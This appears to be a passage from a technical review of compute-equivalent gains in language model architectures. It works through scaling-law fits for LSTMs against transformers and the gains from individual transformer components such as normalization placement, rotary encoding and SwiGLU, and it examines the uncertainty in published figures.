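CEG = [A_old^(1/α_old) / A_new^(1/α_new)] × g^(−(1/α_old − 1/α_new))

When the old method has the smaller exponent, the expression in the last bracket is positive, so the CEG grows as the target loss falls. To express the same result in terms of the old method's budget, C, the experimenter replaces g with A_old·C^(−α_old):

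f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

### A worked example

Gundlach and colleagues report A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for their LSTM, and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for their modern transformer. A is the height of the line at a budget of one FLOP, far below any real training run, so the LSTM's smaller A does not make it the better model.

At a loss of 5.3, the gap above the floor is 3.4. The LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOPs, and the transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.25 × 10^15. The ratio is 6.8. The same calculation at two lower losses gives larger gains:

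| Loss | Gap above the floor | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 6.8× |
| 4.78 | 2.88 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14× |
| 4.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25× |

With these exponents, 1/α_old − 1/α_new is about 4.2, so narrowing the gap between the loss and its floor by 10% multiplies the CEG by about 1.55. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the CEG by about 1.9.

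Gundlach and colleagues give 26× at a loss of 4.4, and both 6.28× and 7.9× at 5.3. Rounding alone could explain why these figures do not match the table. Any LSTM exponent between 0.0665 and 0.0675 rounds to 0.067, and over that range the calculation gives 5.2× to 9.0× at a loss of 5.3 and 18× to 33× at 4.4. Such small changes matter because the formula raises a number to the power 1/α, which is about 15 for the LSTM. A published fit should therefore include at least one more digit of each exponent, or the fitted loss at a budget in the middle of the data.

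The experiment does not support all three rows equally. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines only to points at or above 10^16 FLOPs. Their largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOPs and their largest transformer about 2 × 10^17, by the 6ND approximation. At a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needs eight times more compute than its largest run, so the 25× figure depends on extrapolating the LSTM's line. At a loss of 5.3, both compute budgets are below the range of the fit. When they compared individual training curves at that loss instead of fitted lines, the gain was 5.9×.

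No loss falls within the fitted range of both lines, because even the smallest budget in the transformer's fit gives a lower loss than the largest LSTM. The middle row comes closest, since the LSTM is at the end of its range and the transformer's line extends only slightly below 10^16 FLOPs, where smaller transformers did train. These fits therefore best support a CEG of about 14×, with an LSTM budget of 10^17 FLOPs as the reference compute.

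### How uncertain the result is

Random seeds change the loss slightly from run to run. Porian and colleagues trained small transformers with seven seeds each and found that the scatter shrinks as the loss falls. On RefinedWeb, they assumed a standard deviation of 0.05 for losses above 7 and 0.002 for losses below 3, which implies about 0.01 at a loss of 4.8. An error of that size in the losses of one LSTM and one transformer would make the 14× efficiency gap uncertain by about 6%. The larger scatter on their second dataset would make it uncertain by about 25%. Both estimates come from transformers, so the experimenter should also repeat some of the LSTM runs with different seeds.

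The narrow range of budgets, about a factor of ten for the LSTM, makes the slopes of the lines less certain than their heights. If the losses at the two ends of the LSTM's line each had an independent error of 0.01, the exponent of a line through just those two points would be uncertain by about 0.002. Gundlach and colleagues fitted many more points and report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001 or less for each exponent. However, neighbouring points on a training curve come from the same run, so their errors are correlated and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

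The errors in A and α are also correlated, and ignoring this exaggerates the uncertainty. Lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.066 while keeping A at 39.7 means it needs 87% more compute to reach a loss of 4.4, but the new line no longer fits the measured losses. If A is adjusted so that the line still passes through the middle of the data, the increase is only 5%.

A simple way to estimate the uncertainty in the CEG is to add random noise of a realistic size to each run, refit both lines and recalculate the CEG, perhaps a thousand times. The noise has to shift each training curve as a whole. Readers can use the spread of the resulting CEGs more easily than separate intervals for four fitted numbers.

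The assumed floor has little effect near the measured range. Gundlach and colleagues tried values from 1.6 to 2.2. Redrawing their lines through the same end points with a floor of 2.2 instead of 1.6 raises the LSTM's exponent from 0.061 to 0.074 and the transformer's from 0.083 to 0.106. But because the curves still pass through those end points, the CEG stays at about 14× at a loss of 4.78 and only moves from 24× to 26× at 4.4. The floor would matter more when extrapolating to much larger budgets.

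These calculations do not account for poor tuning, which shifts the measured losses. A gap 5% too wide is enough to double the compute the LSTM seems to need, so tuning could easily outweigh every statistical error here. Gundlach and colleagues also expect tuning, the choice of floor and the dataset to matter more than the fitting procedure.

Another check is to hold back the largest run and predict its loss from the smaller ones. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model on about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly three times the largest budget in their sweep, and its loss of 2.943 matched the trend from their tuned runs. The curves from their less well-tuned setups extrapolated poorly. A successful prediction supports the curve's shape over that range of compute, but both architectures need the test, since one could follow its curve while the other levels off.

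### When the old model never reaches the target loss

If none of the old design's runs reach the target loss, the experimenter can still calculate a minimum CEG by dividing the compute of the largest old run by the compute the new method needs. At a loss of 4.4, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs and the transformer needed 3.4 × 10^16, so the CEG is at least 2.9×. The 25× in the table is an extrapolation, and a report should give both figures. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose a higher loss that both designs reach, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they used 5.3 to compare individual components.

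The old design may also plateau at a loss that no amount of compute can lower. Gundlach and colleagues note that the CEG is then undefined for targets below the plateau, since the old method would need infinite compute to reach them. In the formula, a higher floor replaces E for the old method. As the target approaches that floor, the CEG grows without limit.

A short sweep may be unable to distinguish a plateau from a shallow slope. The published LSTM line has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.067. A curve with a floor of 3.0 and an exponent of 0.104 can pass through the same losses at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs. Between those points, the two curves differ by only about 0.005, less than the likely scatter between seeds. At a loss of 4.4, they give similar CEGs of about 25× and 30×. But under the published line, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOPs to reach a loss of 3.0, while under the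 other curve it would never reach that loss.

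## LSTMs retrained against transformers

The main question in comparing LSTMs with transformers is whether, as training budgets grow, both improve at the same rate. If the transformer's scaling exponent is larger, its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM measured at a small budget understates the gain at a large one.

### Earlier comparisons

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data in several fields and found that a better architecture lowered the loss curve but barely changed its exponent. However, their language models were all recurrent, so they did not compare LSTMs with transformers.

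They also measured the exponent against data instead of compute. The compute exponent also depends on how fast the loss falls with model size, so two architectures can have the same data exponent but benefit differently from more compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in windows of 1,024 tokens. They compared models by the number of parameters outside the embedding table. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a window as well as the transformers, but did worse on later tokens. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in the window, while an LSTM has only what remains in its fixed-size state.

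This comparison suggests why the CEG might grow with scale, although a comparison at equal size does not give a CEG itself. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss is lower on tokens later in the context window, and that it falls more steeply in larger transformers, so larger transformers gain more from the preceding text. If LSTMs cannot do the same, they should fall further behind as both grow.

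Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured compute exponents for LSTMs and transformers on speech instead of text. Their models took as input recordings of English voice commands, cut into 100 frames per second, and predicted ten consecutive frames at each step. The full dataset contained 23,000 hours of speech. Both designs had the same input and prediction layers, with a stack of either LSTM or transformer layers between them.

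With a shared irreducible loss subtracted, the exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers. Halving the remaining loss would take 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, so the transformer's CEG starts below 1 and rises above it only in larger models. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the CEG by about 1.4.

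Droppo and Elibol chose the proportions of the LSTM and the transformer separately, but they describe only one learning rate schedule for both. They also give no confidence intervals for the scaling exponents, which differ by only 0.03. Their result is evidence that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but it doesn't establish by how much.

### The LSTM in the main text experiment

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text. Their scaling exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget multiplies the transformer's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by about 1.9, compared with 1.4 for speech.

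They trained all their models on samples of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The LSTM had a single layer and no dropout. They initialized the forget gate with a bias of +1, a common way to make a new network retain its memory, and left out variants developed after 2018. They also left out the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler variant of the LSTM, citing a 2016 study by Greff and colleagues, which found that such variants did not improve on the standard design.

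The experiment trained LSTMs with a mostly modern recipe that included the AdamW optimizer and cosine learning rate decay.

Gundlach and colleagues first published the paper in November 2025, with LSTMs of up to 11.2 million parameters and CEGs of 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at a loss of 4.4. In their revised version, the largest LSTM has 20.5 million parameters and the CEGs are 7.9× and 29×. They also doubled the batch size to 128 sequences and searched learning rates at 11 model sizes, up from at least four. The gap did not shrink with the finer search, which is mildly reassuring, though the transformers also benefited from that search.

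Part of the gap comes from improvements made to transformers after 2017. In the first version, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 4.69 times as much as the retro transformer, which has four components changed back to early forms. In the revised version, the modern transformer is 5.9× ahead of the LSTM and 2.7× ahead of the retro transformer on individual training curves, which implies a lead of only about 2.2× for the retro transformer over the LSTM.

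The two versions therefore differ by a factor of two in their estimates of the gain from the original switch to transformers at this small scale. In both, the retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so if the CEG grows with compute, most of that growth comes from the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer.

### Where the LSTM's compute went

An LSTM layer has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for new content. In a layer of width u, each set contains u² weights for the current token, u² for the previous hidden state, and u biases. The total is 4u(2u + 1), or about 1.2 million for a width of 384, compared with 19.3 million weights in the embedding table.

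The same arithmetic, applied to the published settings, shows how differently the two designs grow:

| Model | Width | Embedding table | All other weights | Share outside the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LSTM | 32 | 1.6 million | 8,000 | 0.5% |
| Largest LSTM | 384 | 19.3 million | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Smallest transformer | 32 | 1.6 million | about 33,000 | 2% |
| Largest transformer | 256 | 12.9 million | about 16 million | 56% |

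The transformer gains one layer for every 16 units of width, so the number of weights in its layers grows with the cube of the width. The LSTM always has one layer, so the number of weights in it grows only with the square of the width. Widening the LSTM from 320 to 384 adds 3.2 million weights to the table and about 0.4 million to the recurrent layer. Widening the transformer from 224 to 256 adds 1.6 million to the table and about 5.5 million to its layers.

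Because the embedding table also serves as the output layer, about 94% of the largest LSTM's compute goes to scoring the vocabulary. The LSTM's measured exponent therefore mostly reflects the benefit of a wider table and a slightly larger recurrent layer, and is much weaker evidence of what an LSTM gains from more recurrent capacity.

The balance between data and recurrent weights also looks poor. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM was trained on roughly 700 tokens for each weight in its recurrent layer, compared with about 70 for each weight in the largest transformer's layers.

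A differently shaped LSTM could use the same compute better. One example would have a recurrent layer of width 1,024, embeddings of width 256, and a small extra layer that shrinks the hidden state to 256 before prediction. Its recurrent layer would have 5.2 million weights, more than four times as many as the largest LSTM in the experiment. The whole network would have 18.4 million parameters, so it would need less compute per token. Melis and colleagues used a shrinking layer in 2017, so including one would not be an anachronism.

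Reducing the vocabulary would have an even larger effect. With 8,000 tokens, a one-layer LSTM with 20.5 million parameters could have a width of almost 1,200, with over half its weights in the recurrent layer. The transformer would need the same tokenizer and would also use less compute, so the whole comparison would have to be rerun.

Gundlach and colleagues' choice of shape probably understates the LSTM's performance. If better shapes help most at the upper end of the sweep, this choice also makes the LSTM's exponent too small. Measuring the size of these effects would require training LSTMs with other shapes.

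### One layer or two

Gundlach and colleagues tested one alternative, two-layer LSTMs, at the smallest and largest sizes, and the one-layer versions were noticeably better at both. They also point out that one layer worked best for Melis and colleagues at 10 million parameters and fits the proportions recommended by Droppo and Elibol, who used one layer per 256 units of width.

That rule supports one layer for most of the sweep, but it gives one and a half layers at a width of 384 and four at a width of 1,024. A one-layer LSTM extrapolated to large budgets therefore has fewer layers than the rule recommends.

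The two-layer result is also a little surprising. At a width of 384, a second layer adds about 6% to the compute per token. With plentiful web text, extra capacity should seldom make the loss noticeably worse, so the two-layer network may have trained badly.

Stacked LSTMs often need techniques such as layer normalization and residual connections to train. Droppo and Elibol used layer normalization in every layer and a residual connection in every layer except the first. The LSTM settings that Gundlach and colleagues list include neither. The plain LSTM stack that failed in the 2024 xLSTM paper had no residual connections.

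A fairer test of depth would therefore add residual connections and normalization to the two-layer LSTM and retune its learning rate. If the deeper network then performed better at the largest size, the one-layer curve would understate how much LSTMs improve with size, and the error would grow with extrapolation.

### Short windows and a shorter training signal

The experiment used windows of 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens in 1,024-token windows, so the transformer's advantage in this experiment would probably have been greater with longer windows.

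By contrast, cutting the LSTM's training signal into 32-token segments handicaps the LSTM. Training on a mistake could correct only what the network had done since the start of the current segment, about 16 tokens on average, while in the transformer it could correct the use of any earlier token in the window, about 64 on average.

Testing backpropagation through all 128 tokens would take more memory but almost no additional FLOPs. The improvement might be small at first, because a bias of +1 starts the forget gate at about 0.73, and after 32 steps less than a ten-thousandth of the cell's original content remains. The gradient shrinks about as much over 32 steps backwards. But training can raise the gate towards 1 in the parts of the cell that benefit from a longer memory, and those parts would gain from backpropagation over more tokens.

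The effects of the two settings could partly cancel out at one budget, but there is no reason to expect this at every budget. An experimenter could separate the effects by training the LSTM with and without the cut, then comparing both versions with the transformer in windows of 128 and 1,024 tokens.

### Does the exponent gap apply to LSTMs in general?

Gundlach and colleagues defend their baseline on the grounds that they tuned all their designs with equal resources and that their results agree well with earlier work. They accept that a thorough search at every scale might still improve the LSTM's scaling.

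The speech experiment is the best independent evidence that transformers have a larger exponent than LSTMs. Its LSTMs had several layers, normalization and residual connections, and they did not have to score a vocabulary. According to the published formulas, the LSTM itself held most of the weights in the networks with two or more layers. Transformers still had the larger exponent, so the direction of the difference does not depend on the unusual shape of the LSTM in the text experiment.

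The ratio of exponents in text would match the ratio in speech if the LSTM's exponent were 0.079 instead of 0.067. Over the tenfold range of budgets in the LSTM's fit, that would require its loss to be about 0.08 lower at the largest budget and unchanged at the smallest.

Improvements of that size are plausible. The shrinking layer that Melis and colleagues used improved some LSTMs by 2 to 5 points of perplexity, which lowers the loss by 0.03 to 0.08 at a perplexity of about 60. The gain could be larger or smaller on web text. But a better shape, a longer training signal and a well-trained second layer could together close much of the gap between the two ratios.

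According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain from LSTMs to transformers at 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOPs. Extending the fitted lines to an LSTM budget of 10^19 FLOPs gives about 49×, at the top of that range. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on extending the LSTM line to a hundred times the compute of its largest run. Taking 10^19 FLOPs as the transformer's budget instead would give more than 200×.

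Transformers therefore probably gain more from additional compute than the original LSTM does. But the exponent of 0.067 is for a one-layer LSTM with a large vocabulary and a short training signal, and other LSTMs could well have a higher one.

### Recurrent networks redesigned for parallel training

Newer recurrent networks compete much more closely with transformers, but most of them alter the LSTM so that it no longer has to train token by token. The obstacle is in the gates. For the forget gate and the cell state, the original equations are:

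f_t = σ(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b)

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t

Here x_t is the current token, h_(t−1) is the previous hidden state, c_t is the cell state, i_t is the input gate, and z_t is the new content. W and U are tables of weights, b is the bias, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The other gates and the new content have similar equations. Because of the term U·h_(t−1), a computer must finish one token before calculating the gates for the next.

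Feng and colleagues removed this term in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024). A computer can then calculate the gates and new content for all tokens at once. The update of the cell also becomes linear, so two steps combine into one:

c_2 = f_2·f_1·c_0 + (f_2·i_1·z_1 + i_2·z_2)

The minimal LSTM can process 128 tokens in seven rounds instead of 128 steps, because a computer can combine neighbouring steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This design makes training much more parallel, but it removes a defining feature of the LSTM, since the gates no longer depend on what the network has already read. Good results from the minimal LSTM therefore show that a simpler gated network works well, but they do not measure how well the original architecture performs.

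The change also has a drawback. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) notes that networks with linear updates can represent fewer functions and can fail at state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step, such as who holds a ball after a long series of passes. The original LSTM has nonlinear updates, so it does not have this particular restriction.

xLSTM goes further from the original. The version that Beck and colleagues trained for their scaling laws consists entirely of a new kind of cell, called mLSTM, which stores its memory in a matrix instead of a list. Its gates also ignore the previous hidden state. The network alternates these cells with the small feed-forward networks found in transformers, so it resembles a transformer in which a recurrent cell has taken the place of attention.

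This network had a lower loss than transformers modelled on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, at every compute budget from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Even the smallest of these budgets is almost 30 times that of the largest LSTM in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues.

Two features of the comparison help xLSTM. Beck and colleagues, some of whom invented xLSTM, trained both designs with a recipe they had derived from an earlier xLSTM, and that recipe may suit the transformer less well. Their main runs also used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. In a transformer with a width of 2,048, comparing all pairs of positions adds about a third to the compute at that length, but only about 0.5% at 128 tokens.

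When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the best model at each compute budget, xLSTM and the transformer fell close to the same line, so the two were about equally good at a given size. xLSTM did better at a given budget largely because its recurrent step takes less compute, which allowed a larger model. That advantage should be much smaller on shorter sequences.

xLSTM is a new architecture, so its success cannot give the CEG of transformers over the LSTM of 2017. It does show that a network can summarize the past in a memory of fixed size and still scale as well as a transformer over this range. The old LSTM's weaker scaling must therefore come from something more specific, such as its small memory, its arrangement in layers or the way people trained it.

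### Keeping the nonlinear cell

Two recent methods keep the nonlinear update but change the training procedure. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats the hidden states of a whole sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations. It starts from a guess, replaces the nonlinear equations with linear ones that are accurate near that guess, and solves those in parallel. Repeating this a few times gives the same states as processing the sequence token by token.

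*ParaRNN* applies the method to adapted LSTMs and GRUs with billions of parameters, which performed competitively with modern architectures without losing training speed. To keep the equations manageable, the paper simplifies the weights in U so that each unit responds only to its own previous state. In the original LSTM, every unit can also respond to the previous state of every other unit. *ParaRNN* is therefore closer to retraining an old design than xLSTM is, but its networks are still modified LSTMs.

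Parallel training mainly saves time. Each round of solving repeats calculations for the whole sequence, so this method can use more FLOPs than token-by-token training while taking far fewer hours. A CEG measured in FLOPs would count the extra rounds against the LSTM but omit the hours saved. For this kind of method, experimenters should report both FLOPs and training hours.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* uses a transformer as a teacher. The teacher compresses a passage into a fixed-size memory, from which a second network must predict the text that follows. The recurrent network then learns to produce the teacher's next memory from its current memory and the next token. Since the teacher supplies all the memories, the recurrent network can train on many steps at once.

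A short second phase runs the recurrent network on its own memories, because small errors otherwise build up as it processes text. This phase does process tokens one at a time.

The method beat standard training at predicting children's stories one character at a time and images one pixel at a time. Some of the recurrent networks had LSTM gates, and an additional test used ordinary stacked LSTMs. That additional test is a genuine retraining experiment because it keeps the old architecture and changes only the training recipe.

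The results suggest that standard training limits how well recurrent networks handle long sequences. On artificial tasks, networks trained the standard way struggled even to retrieve a piece of information from a long sequence, while networks trained with the new method coped with much longer ones. They still failed to recall which value belonged to which key. The experiments used a recurrent network built from transformer parts, so they are only indirect evidence about LSTMs. If the same holds for LSTMs, some of their weakness on later tokens could come from the training recipe instead of the architecture.

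The experiments were small and did not compare the LSTMs with transformers at equal compute. Any such comparison would have to include the compute used to train the teacher, which grows with the square of the length of text it reads. Training an LSTM this way also requires a transformer, so nobody could have done it before 2017.

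## Early transformers rebuilt and retrained

Language models still use transformers, but current ones differ from the 2017 design in many parts. Rebuilding the early design shows how much those later changes help, separately from the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers. The gains are modest at the scales researchers have tested, and they look larger when researchers restore the old parts one at a time than when they restore them all at once.

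### The parts that changed

The early forms below are the ones Gundlach and colleagues put into their retro transformer.

| Part | Early form | Current form | What the part does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Sine and cosine values added to each token | Rotary encoding | Gives the network information about word order |
| Normalization type | Layer normalization | RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a workable size |
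| Normalization placement | After each attention or feed-forward step | Before each step | Decides whether the residual path runs through the normalization |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | Makes the feed-forward network nonlinear |
| Learning rate schedule | Decline with the square root of the step number | Cosine-shaped decline | Sets how fast the updates shrink |

Rotary encoding turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. For one pair of numbers, the match between a query q at position m and a key k at position n becomes:

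match = q · R((n − m)θ)k

R is a rotation by the angle in brackets, and θ is the angle per token. The match depends on how far apart the two tokens are, whereas the sine and cosine values encode each position separately. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that rotary encoding adds almost no computation and no new parameters.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The placement matters more. If x is the input to a step and F is the step itself, the two arrangements are:

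after: x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

before: x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

In the second arrangement, each step only adds to x, so the training signal can reach the early layers without passing through every normalization. The first arrangement becomes harder to train as the network gets deeper.

GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. SwiGLU computes two versions of the input, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other, so the first version controls how much of the second gets through. The original 2017 transformer used a simpler function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The retro transformer also keeps AdamW and trains without dropout, so most of its recipe is modern.

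### Restoring one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Each run trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs. They tried three learning rates for each variant and extended the range if the best one was at either end. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

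| Change from old to new | Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) |
|---|---|
| Normalization after each step to before it (both RMSNorm) | 1.87× |
| Sine and cosine positions to rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm (both before each step) | 1.09× |
| Older learning rate schedules to cosine | less than 1.05× |

Moving the normalization accounts for about half of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The SwiGLU figure adjusts for the extra parameters it needs. The gain from rotary encoding probably depends on context length. Its designers wanted longer and more flexible contexts, and these runs used windows of only 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite another test that found a gain of only 10% to 30%.

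The network was also very small. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a transformer of this size has about four layers and around nine tenths of its parameters in the embedding table. None of the first four changes affects that table, and using it to score the vocabulary takes most of the computation. Four layers are also too few to show how normalization placement affects a deep network.

### Restoring four parts together

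The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues put all the old parts back at once (counting the type and placement of normalization as one part), the modern transformer's gain over the retro one was only 1.33×. Including the switch from the LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, compared with a measured gain of 7.9×.

The contrast between 3.55× and 1.33× exaggerates the effect, because the 3.55× is the product of separate gains measured from individual training curves, while the 1.33× comes from lines fitted to the scaling runs. Measured from individual curves, the gain from all four parts together is 2.7×, so by that measure multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by about 30%.

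The 2.7× is also the better figure for a loss of 5.3, which both transformers reach with less compute than the fitted lines cover. The published coefficients are too coarse to check the 1.33×. They give a gain of 1.0× at a loss of 5.3 and 1.1× at 4.4, but rounding of the exponents alone could move the 1.0× to anywhere between about 0.7× and 1.4×.

Some overstatement remains, for two likely reasons. The first is that the parts depend on one another. Developers chose rotary encoding, SwiGLU and the cosine schedule for networks that normalized before each sublayer. Normalizing after each sublayer may suit the early schedule, which starts lowering the learning rate as soon as the warm-up ends, better than the cosine schedule, which keeps the rate high for longer. If so, restoring only the original placement of normalization creates a mismatch that neither the complete early design nor the complete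 modern one has, and part of the measured loss of efficiency comes from that mismatch.

Tuning is the other reason. The single reversions were initially tried at three learning rates, while the retro transformer was tried at eight for each of 11 widths. Tuning a variant poorly exaggerates the value of the part it lacks, and multiplying the gains together compounds these errors.

Training every combination of the four parts, each in its two forms, would separate these explanations. There are 16 such networks, and training each at eight learning rates would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs in total at this size, roughly as much compute as the largest single transformer in the scaling runs.

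### Nearly equal exponents

The fitted scaling exponents are 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so each tenfold increase in the retro transformer's compute raises the CEG by about 10%. The same increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles it.

The difference of 0.004 between the two exponents is larger than the published confidence intervals, but a small tuning error could produce it. If the retro transformer's loss were about 0.025 too high at the largest budget and correct at the smallest, the true exponents would be equal.

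Gundlach and colleagues conclude that each of the four changes has a negligible effect on the exponent. This is likely, but a joint test does not prove it, because one change could become more useful with scale while another becomes less useful. The largest network in the sweep had 16 layers, so the result is weak evidence about much deeper ones.

Gundlach and colleagues note that several of the changes with modest gains, including RMSNorm and newer schedules, also make training noticeably more stable, which a CEG does not measure.

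### Adding new parts to an early design

Sanderson and colleagues instead added newer parts to a plain baseline. They used nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained every version for 50,000 steps on web text. They calculated each version's CEG by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps it needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Addition | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
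|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Here the separate gains multiply almost exactly, falling short by about 5%. One reason may be that only two of the additions change what the network computes. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data inside the chip. It cut training time for the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its CEG in FLOPs should be 1. The 1.06× in the first column therefore roughly indicates the noise, and the 5% shortfall is no larger.

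Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization and rotary encoding as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. However, the combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Both sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the larger model had less training text per parameter, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of size.

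The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention, which lets each token use only some of the earlier tokens, has a lowest loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline, but a CEG of 0.964. A version that ends below the baseline's loss must have matched it within 50,000 steps, so its CEG cannot be less than 1. The figures in the second column need checking before anyone uses them to infer a trend with scale.

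### Modifications that failed to carry over

Modern transformers use few of the changes that researchers have proposed since 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented several dozen of these changes in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, with an encoder to read the input text and a decoder to write the output. Unlike the original 2017 transformer, it normalized before each step and encoded relative positions.

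They trained each version for 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens each, then tested it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. Separate translation tests used no pre-training. To measure chance variation, they also trained each version five times for an eighth of the full length.

Among the changes that helped, SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 while making each step about 5% faster. The baseline's loss fell from 2.182 to 1.838 as training grew eightfold. At that average rate, the baseline would need about 1.35 times as many steps to match the loss with SwiGLU and about 1.1 times as many to match the loss with RMSNorm. Both estimates are rough and probably a little low, since the loss curve flattens towards the end. Still, the RMSNorm estimate is close to the 1.09× that Gundlach and colleagues measured on a network about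 60 times smaller.

More ambitious redesigns did badly. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, finished at 1.863, and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, finished at 2.053. Most of the successful changes either were simple, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase as the experiment.

Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which could favour the baseline those settings suited. To test this, they tried 25 other configurations on the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should not need special settings. That is a reasonable standard for choosing a component, but fixed settings do not give each design its lowest possible loss. Faulty reimplementation is a less likely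 explanation. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The researchers scored the models on 12 benchmarks and used three baseline runs to estimate the noise. Six modifications scored higher than noise would explain, but only two still did after a correction for the number tested.

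One of those two, HybridNorm, puts normalization before attention but after the feed-forward network. It improved the 24-layer model, but at 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, training broke down in all three attempts, between training steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the known instability of normalization placed after a sublayer. Different settings might have prevented the failure, but it suggests that an early transformer could fall much further behind at depths the retro experiment did not reach.

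### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly text collections

Patel and Han tested whole model designs instead of single parts, and also varied the training text. Their seven designs run from GPT-2 for 2019 to OLMo-2 for 2025. Changes between the two include rotary encoding, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, new positions for normalization layers, normalized queries and keys, a penalty that keeps output scores from growing too large, and better starting weights, optimizer settings and schedules.

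The first of the seven text collections is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, which contains text selected from far larger web scrapes by a classifier trained to recognize useful text.

Patel and Han trained at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters, and so the number of tokens, to find the balance that gave each combination the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, windows of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens.

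They mainly tuned the peak learning rate. For each design, they swept it at five anchor points, covering three model sizes and two token-to-parameter ratios, and fitted a formula to the best values. The formula had the same exponents for all the designs except OLMo-2, but a separate constant for each. For OLMo-2, they used the published rule, which its developers had derived from small models of this size. They also checked that the chosen rates were at or near the best at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs.

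To calculate a gain, they took the benchmark score of the reference at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer design or collection reached it. At 10^19 FLOPs the results were:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Training text | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
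| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

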